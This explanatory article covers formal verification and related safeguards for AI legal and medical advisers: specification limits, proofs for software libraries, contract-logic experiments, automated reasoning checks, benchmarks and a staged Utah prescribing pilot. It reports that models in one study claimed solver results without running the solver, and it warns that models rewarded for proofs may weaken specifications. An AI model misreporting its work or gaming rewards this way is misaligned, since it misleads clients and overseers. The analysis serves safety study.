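Some specifications can be verified without a model of the world, such as "Never recommend the 10 mg dose when the recorded eGFR is 30 or below", which concerns only the program's input and output. A proof that the program meets the specification "Never damage the patient's kidneys" would need a model of the body, because that specification concerns an outcome. The AI system can remain a black box as long as a verifier checks each output before anyone acts on it.

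Errors in the world model add up over time. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a system that takes *n* steps, where the model is wrong at each step with probability at most ε. If the system is proved to meet its specification in the model, it will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If a ventilator program issued 120 instructions over ten days, and its model of the lungs had a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong each time, the guaranteed probability would be 0.999¹²⁰, or about 89 percent.

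The proposal sketches a medical diagnosis agent whose specification is to diagnose diseases precisely and recommend effective treatments. The agent's world model covers the human body and environmental causes of disease. The specification states a goal but is not yet formal, because a solver would need an exact definition of which treatments count as effective for which patients.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0 (none) to level 7 (everything people might want, in every context). A dose limit is at level 3, which covers hand-written specifications of limited properties. At level 4, a logical formula can contain a trained network that recognizes a concept such as frailty. A hospital could then prove that no patient the network classifies as frail gets a 10 mg dose, but not that the network classifies patients correctly.

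### Objections to the proposal

Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately. First, the model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee accordingly. Second, if an AI system could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, that would show that accurate models are possible. Third, every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

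The reply about dangerous plans barely applies to legal and medical advice, because a chatbot can harm a patient with one wrong sentence even if it can't predict anything about that patient's future. The point about assumptions is stronger, but some approaches assume much less than others. For example, a randomized trial can show that a drug works without any model of how it works, as long as future patients resemble those in the trial.

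Specification is the bigger obstacle for an adviser. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on many facts about the world. Forbidding only the advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. Harm also has borderline cases. A measurable substitute for harm may stop working once a system optimizes for it (Goodhart's law). For example, if a hospital specified that few patients should return within 30 days of discharge, a system could meet the target by keeping people in the hospital longer.

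They reply that most other approaches to AI safety need specifications too, and that AI systems can help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two specifications disagree. A solver can already find such cases for two encodings of the same law, but a person still has to decide which answer is right.

In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about proofs but wants people to name the properties that were proved instead of calling software "formally verified". Keles compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. Engineers can define precisely what an engine should do, but there is no formula for a good seat, and advice to a worried patient is more like the seat.

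By late 2026, the verifier had advanced much further than the other two components, but this progress was in the proposal's software examples, not its medical one.

### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Its model Claude wrote the proofs in a project with the company Theorem. Such proofs used to take experts years, even for small programs. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, with about 8,700 lines of code.

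The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. According to a Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the team automatically converted these tests into formal specifications, and Claude proved them in the proof assistant Rocq. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, but nobody has to read them because Rocq checks every step. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

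Each proof shows that a test program handles every input under 64 MB without crashing. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 test programs and apply to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, not to every computer.

The specifications were also easy to write, because "does not crash" means the same thing for every library. No comparable specification covers all legal and medical advice, and a program can give thousands of tenants the wrong deadline without crashing. Programmers call such a fault a logic bug, and a solver can't check for one until someone has written down the rule it breaks. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines logic bugs as conflicts with the implicit rules for how software should work, and notes that automated tools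 rarely detect them.

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected that once proofs became easy to produce, the difficulty would shift to defining the specification, and recent results support this. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who write for a formal verification company, cite results from an AI agent that translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean. Lean accepted 89.5 percent of the agent's statements as well-formed, but only 60.5 percent matched the original meaning.

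In another example, a model had to formalize the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 5 × 9 = 45. The model declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible condition, so the false claim became provable.

A drug rule could fail the same way. If a programmer mistyped a condition as "eGFR above 30 and below 20", a solver would confirm that no patient who meets it receives a dangerous dose, because no patient can meet it. A simple safeguard is to have the solver produce, for every rule, at least one possible patient who meets its conditions.

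### Properties of advice that people can specify

The table gives some properties that an engineer could prove about an adviser, and ways in which the advice could still be wrong.

| Property | What the proof would show | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dose limit | No patient with a recorded eGFR of 30 or below gets the 10 mg dose | The record is out of date |
| Drug conflicts | The program never recommends two drugs that conflict according to its list | The list omits a conflict |
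| Deadline | The date follows from the start date and the calendar rules | The letter arrived on another day |
| Missing data | If a required field is empty, the program refers the case to a person | The field contains a wrong value |
| Equal treatment | Changing only a patient's name never changes the advice | The address reveals the same information as the name |

The choice of formal language also affects which properties an engineer can state. TLA+, a language for specifying how systems behave over time, has operators for "always" and "eventually". An engineer could use both to write that whenever a required field is empty, the program eventually refers the case. But TLA+ can't express every property, as Wayne (2026) points out in *What TLA+ can and can't check*. Its formulas describe one run of a system at a time, whereas checking that two patients are treated equally requires comparing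 two runs. An engineer can get around this by modeling a system that processes both patients side by side.

Changing the formal language would not be enough to specify proportionate treatment. Suppose chemotherapy might give an 88-year-old three more months of life, most of them with severe nausea. A programmer could require the expected benefit to exceed the expected burden, but somebody would have to put a number on each, as with the considerations for fair dealing. Sound advice is even harder to specify because it also depends on which questions the adviser asks and which options it mentions.

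Deadlines are much easier. They also matter a great deal, since missed deadlines account for 28 percent of malpractice claims, according to an Oregon newsletter for lawyers that Heydari and Leowald cite. Some of the lawyers who missed deadlines presumably forgot the date rather than miscalculated it, and a correct calculator would have helped them only if it also sent reminders.

Heydari and Leowald use the German Civil Code as their example. If an event starts a one-month period, the day of the event doesn't count. If the final month has no matching day, the period ends on the last day of that month. A deadline on a weekend or public holiday moves to the next working day. If a letter that starts a one-month period arrives on 31 January 2026, the period would end on Saturday, 28 February, so the deadline moves to Monday, 2 March.

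Two of the properties they would verify are that the deadline never falls before the event and never falls before the unadjusted deadline. Both are true but weak. In their summary of the Code, the period ends on "the day corresponding to the day preceding the trigger". If a letter arriving on 10 March starts a one-month period, a programmer who took this literally would calculate 9 April. The correct date under the Code is 10 April, because a period that starts with an event ends on the day with the same number as the event. The wrong date satisfies both properties, but a lawyer who compared the program with the statute would catch the mistake, and so would a test with a known answer.

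### An upper limit on the chance of a wrong result

A program's result can be wrong because the encoding is wrong for the case, because an input is wrong, or because the program executes the encoding incorrectly. If none of these happens, the result is right. The probability that at least one of several things happens is never greater than the sum of their probabilities, so:

```
P(wrong result) ≤ P(encoding wrong for this case)
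                + P(input 1 wrong) + ... + P(input n wrong)
                + P(faulty execution)
```

An encoding is wrong for a case if it misstates the law or guideline, if another rule should have applied, or if there is a good reason to depart from the rule. The inputs include judgments and any recorded data that might be wrong.

Suppose a program needs five input judgments, each 95 percent reliable, and everything else is perfect. The chance of at least one error is at most 5 × 0.05, or 25 percent, whether or not the errors are independent. If they are independent, the chance is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6 percent. If they always occur together, perhaps because a doctor opened the wrong patient's file, the chance is only 5 percent.

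The actual share of wrong results may be lower, because a wrong input doesn't always change the result. Under the invented housing rule, a tenant who never gave notice isn't allowed to leave, so misjudging whether the defect is serious makes no difference.

A proof can remove only the last term, which is the error from faulty execution. If the encoding is wrong in 2 percent of cases and faulty execution adds 1 percent, the limit is 28 percent, and the other 25 points come from unreliable inputs. A proof of perfect execution lowers the limit to 27 percent, while making each input 99 percent reliable would lower it from 28 to 8 percent. The proof removes the execution error only if its model of the computer is accurate. Keles notes that proofs about compiled programs still depend on models of the processor and the operating system.

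The reliability of an input judgment is hard to measure, because raters can have a high kappa (a measure of their agreement) and still be wrong. For a term such as "reasonable", there may be no authoritative answer to compare their judgments with until a court has decided.

### Contract clauses under strict logic

Some errors come from assumptions that nobody wrote down. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, studied these in real nondisclosure agreements. Each example in their data pairs a contract clause with a statement that might follow from it. The existing labels reflected ordinary legal interpretation, and the team replaced them with strict logical ones:

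- *Entailment*: the clause cannot be true while the statement is false.
- *Contradiction*: the clause and the statement cannot both be true.
- *Neutral*: neither of these holds.

The label changed from entailment to neutral in 71 examples, from contradiction to neutral in 18, and in other ways in 20. The paper gives the number of relabeled examples as 400, but its totals add up to 500, so the share that changed is between 22 and 27 percent.

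In one example, an agreement lets the recipient use information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. A lawyer would readily infer that the recipient may not use it for any purpose the agreement doesn't state. This doesn't follow logically, because the agreement might not state the purpose of the disclosure. Two annotators agreed on 81 percent of the strict labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.627, so even these labels required judgment.

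The researchers then tested five language models. In the first two columns of the table, the model chose a label without producing formulas. In the third, it translated the texts into logical formulas and chose the label itself. In the fourth, the researchers ran a solver on the model's formulas. The figures are percentages of correct labels. Always choosing the most common label would score 48%.

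| Model | Simple prompt | Detailed prompt | Formulas, model answers | Formulas, solver answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1 | 53.2 | 83.0 | 74.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 68.4 | 62.2 | 64.2 | 45.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0 | 58.8 | 65.3 | 60.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 65.1 | 61.5 | 69.1 | 48.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9 | 40.0 | 58.6 | 42.1 |

Three of the five models did best when they answered from their own formulas. The solver scored lower partly because some of the programs never ran. After three rounds of repair, 23.6 percent of DeepSeek's programs and 28.7 percent of Llama's were still unusable.

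All of Claude's programs were usable, but the published figures for Claude conflict. In a separate breakdown, the solver's errors on Claude's formulas add up to only 12 percent, which would make the solver 88 percent accurate and better than Claude's own answers. It is therefore unclear from these results whether the strongest model in the study needed the solver.

The models also misreported how they reached their answers. The prompt told them to run the solver, but they often gave a result without running it, and that result differed from the solver's actual result. Wang and colleagues call this "scope laundering". Its rate ranged from 15.3 percent of cases for GPT-OSS to 52.5 percent for Qwen, or 28.6 percent for Qwen when unusable programs are excluded. A client given such an answer would wrongly believe that a solver had confirmed it. Developers can prevent this by having ordinary software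 run the solver and display its output directly.

When a result is neutral, Wang and colleagues suggest using a solver to find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change the answer. A lawyer can then decide whether to accept them. In the example above, the lawyer would only have to check whether the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure.

### Commercial automated-reasoning checks

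Amazon Web Services sells a similar method called Automated Reasoning checks. A company uploads a policy, such as its rules on parental leave. A language model translates the policy into logical rules, which the company can review and correct. When a chatbot answers an employee's question, a model translates the question and answer into the same formal language. A solver then tests whether the answer follows from the policy, contradicts it or depends on further assumptions.

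Models can mistranslate a question or an answer. To reduce this risk, Bayless and colleagues (2025) had models translate the same text several times and used a solver to check that the translations were equivalent. Heydari and Leowald cite the 99 percent soundness reported in that paper, *A Neurosymbolic Approach to NL Formalization and Verification*, which means the system almost never approved a statement that didn't follow from the policy.

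A checker can achieve high soundness by rejecting many correct answers. Suppose a chatbot gives 800 right answers and 200 wrong ones, and a checker approves half of the right answers and 1 percent of the wrong ones. The checker approves 402 answers, only two of which are wrong, but it holds back 400 right answers that somebody may have to review. An approved answer can still mislead an employee if they described their situation incorrectly or if the company's policy is unlawful.

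### Formally verified law as a training signal

Heydari and Leowald would also use a checker to train legal AI. Their proposed process has four steps.

1. Experts formalize some laws by hand, in an extension of Catala that can represent obligations, permissions and dates.
2. A language model writes several candidate programs for each legal text.
3. A checker scores each program. A well-formed program that passes its tests gets full marks, a well-formed one that fails some checks gets partial marks, and a malformed one gets zero.
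4. Training makes the model more likely to write programs like those that beat the average of their group.

The training method subtracts the group's average score from each program's score, then divides by the group's standard deviation. If four programs score 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.35. The best program gets +1.41, the worst gets −1.41 and the other two get 0.

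Heydari and Leowald argue that a model cannot game this reward, because the checker is deterministic and never rewards a program it cannot certify. A persuasive tone won't influence a solver, but a model can still earn the full reward for a wrong encoding if no test exposes the mistake. Tolmach and Klaus warn that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement it has to prove.

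The proposal's defenses include expert review of difficult cases and tests based on worked examples from legal commentary. Software could also generate hundreds of thousands of test inputs. These inputs can reveal conflicts and gaps in a program, but somebody still has to supply the legally correct answers.

Heydari and Leowald apply their structural checks for open standards to the American test for whether an activity affects interstate commerce enough for Congress to regulate it. The test has five factors, including whether the activity is economic and whether the law requires a link to interstate movement. A language model evaluates each factor, and the checker confirms that all five are present and in order.

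Even these structural checks contain an interpretation of the law. One of them flags an argument as inconsistent if it counts the link to interstate movement in favor of regulation, because an earlier part of the test should already have settled such a case. The factor could then never help justify a regulation at this stage, so it would be odd for the test to include it.

Heydari and Leowald expect precedents to settle more and more open questions, which the checker could then assess. But one of the cases they cite shows that a settled answer can change. An American appeals court relied on an earlier ruling about a construction platform to decide that a dredge was not a "vessel". The Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2005 and held that the dredge was a vessel, so a checker built on the earlier ruling would have rewarded the wrong answer.

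Heydari and Leowald accept that a verified program may encode the wrong law, but argue that other AI systems can also get the law wrong, as well as invent facts and miscalculate. That may well be true on average, although they have not yet tested their design against other legal AI. But a wrong encoding gives everyone in the same position the same wrong answer, as Robodebt did, whereas a chatbot's misreadings can vary from one user to the next.

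### Testing medical models without proof

Developers can test a medical chatbot even if they can't specify good advice. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (Tan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes CPGBench, a test built from 32,155 recommendations in 3,418 guidelines. For each recommendation, a language model wrote a conversation in which a clinician applies it. The researchers cut the conversation off just before the clinician applied the recommendation and asked eight other models for the next reply. A judge model then decided whether each reply was consistent with the recommendation.

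The table shows four of the eight models. For the detection score, a model saw the complete conversation and had to identify the recommendation in it. The last column covers 6,632 recommendations for which a mistake or delay could cause death or severe harm within hours to days.

| Model | Detected (%) | Followed (%) | Followed, safety-critical (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5 | 63.2 | 61.3 |
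| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.6 | 50.0 | 48.7 |
| GPT-4o | 82.7 | 41.8 | 39.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.4 | 21.8 | 16.7 |

All eight models followed the safety-critical recommendations less often than they followed the full set of recommendations. The models date from April 2024 to August 2025, and current ones probably do better.

The scores do not measure how often the models gave bad advice. The judge could fail a reply for asking another question before recommending anything, even though a good doctor might do the same. In other cases the judge was too lenient, such as when it accepted a vague mention of immunotherapy where the guideline recommended a particular drug, tebentafusp. Clinicians also rated only 44.3 percent of the conversations they reviewed as entirely free of clinically unreasonable content.

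A test like this covers things that a proof about a drug rule leaves out, such as whether the model understood the patient's description, but it also has limits that a proof doesn't. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that test results apply only if later inputs resemble those in the test, and real patients may describe their symptoms very differently from patients invented by a language model.

### Referral and appeal

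Engineers can prove that an AI adviser always refers a case to a person when it detects a problem, such as an empty field, two conflicting rules or translations that disagree, but they cannot prove that it detects every case that needs a person. For example, it may be unable to distinguish a wrong but plausible blood test result from a correct one.

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring a system for signs that its world model is wrong, with a safe backup ready to take over. They note that a self-driving car cannot safely switch itself off in traffic. A medical chatbot can more safely stop giving advice, but a patient with chest pain would still need another way to get help.

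People who are given reasons for a decision and a right to appeal it can challenge a wrong encoding or input. Heydari and Leowald's system would give the legal provision, the calculated value and an explanation in ordinary language for every step. A tenant could then see that the program had treated a broken boiler as a minor defect, and contest only that judgment. A language model would write the explanation after the check, so a mistake in the explanation could not change the verified result, but it could lead the tenant to contest the wrong step.

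An appeal helps only people who know they can make one, and some harm is irreversible by the time anyone hears the appeal. For example, a patient who has had a severe reaction to a drug gains little from a ruling that the prescription was wrong.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Another safeguard is to give a system more autonomy only as evidence about it accumulates. A state-approved pilot that takes this approach began in Utah on October 5, 2026, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). An AI system from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of topical treatments. The physician's role changes in three stages.

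| Patients | Physician's role |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews the decisions afterward |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample |

Utah already allowed another company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications. Before a renewal, a doctor has diagnosed the patient and chosen the drug, but Nolla's system has to do both itself.

The drug list and the approval rule are easy to specify. An engineer could prove that every prescription comes from the list and that none of the first 100 goes out without a physician's approval. No such proof could show that a patient has acne rather than rosacea, which can look similar. But the list limits the harm from a wrong diagnosis. For example, it excludes isotretinoin, an oral acne drug that can cause severe birth defects.

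The stages provide some statistical evidence. If physicians find no serious errors among *n* patients, the 95 percent upper limit on the error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. That is about 3 percent after 100 patients and 0.6 percent after 500. The stages can easily miss rare problems, since an error that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 61 percent chance of not occurring among the first 500.

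The value of the weekly checks depends on sample size. Suppose that each week the system treats 400 patients and makes a serious error with four of them, and a physician reviews 20 of the cases at random. The chance that the sample includes at least one error is about 19 percent in a single week and 87 percent over ten weeks. By then the system would have made 40 serious errors.

These figures assume that physicians recognize every error they review. A physician who has approved 80 good prescriptions in a row may look less carefully at the next one. If the physician sees only the photographs and answers that the AI received, a patient's wrong answer could mislead them both.

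The results from the first 500 patients may also not apply if the company updates its model or starts treating different patients. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited period, after which it stops or switches to a safe mode unless somebody verifies it again. Utah could similarly require physicians to once again approve the first 100 prescriptions after every major update.
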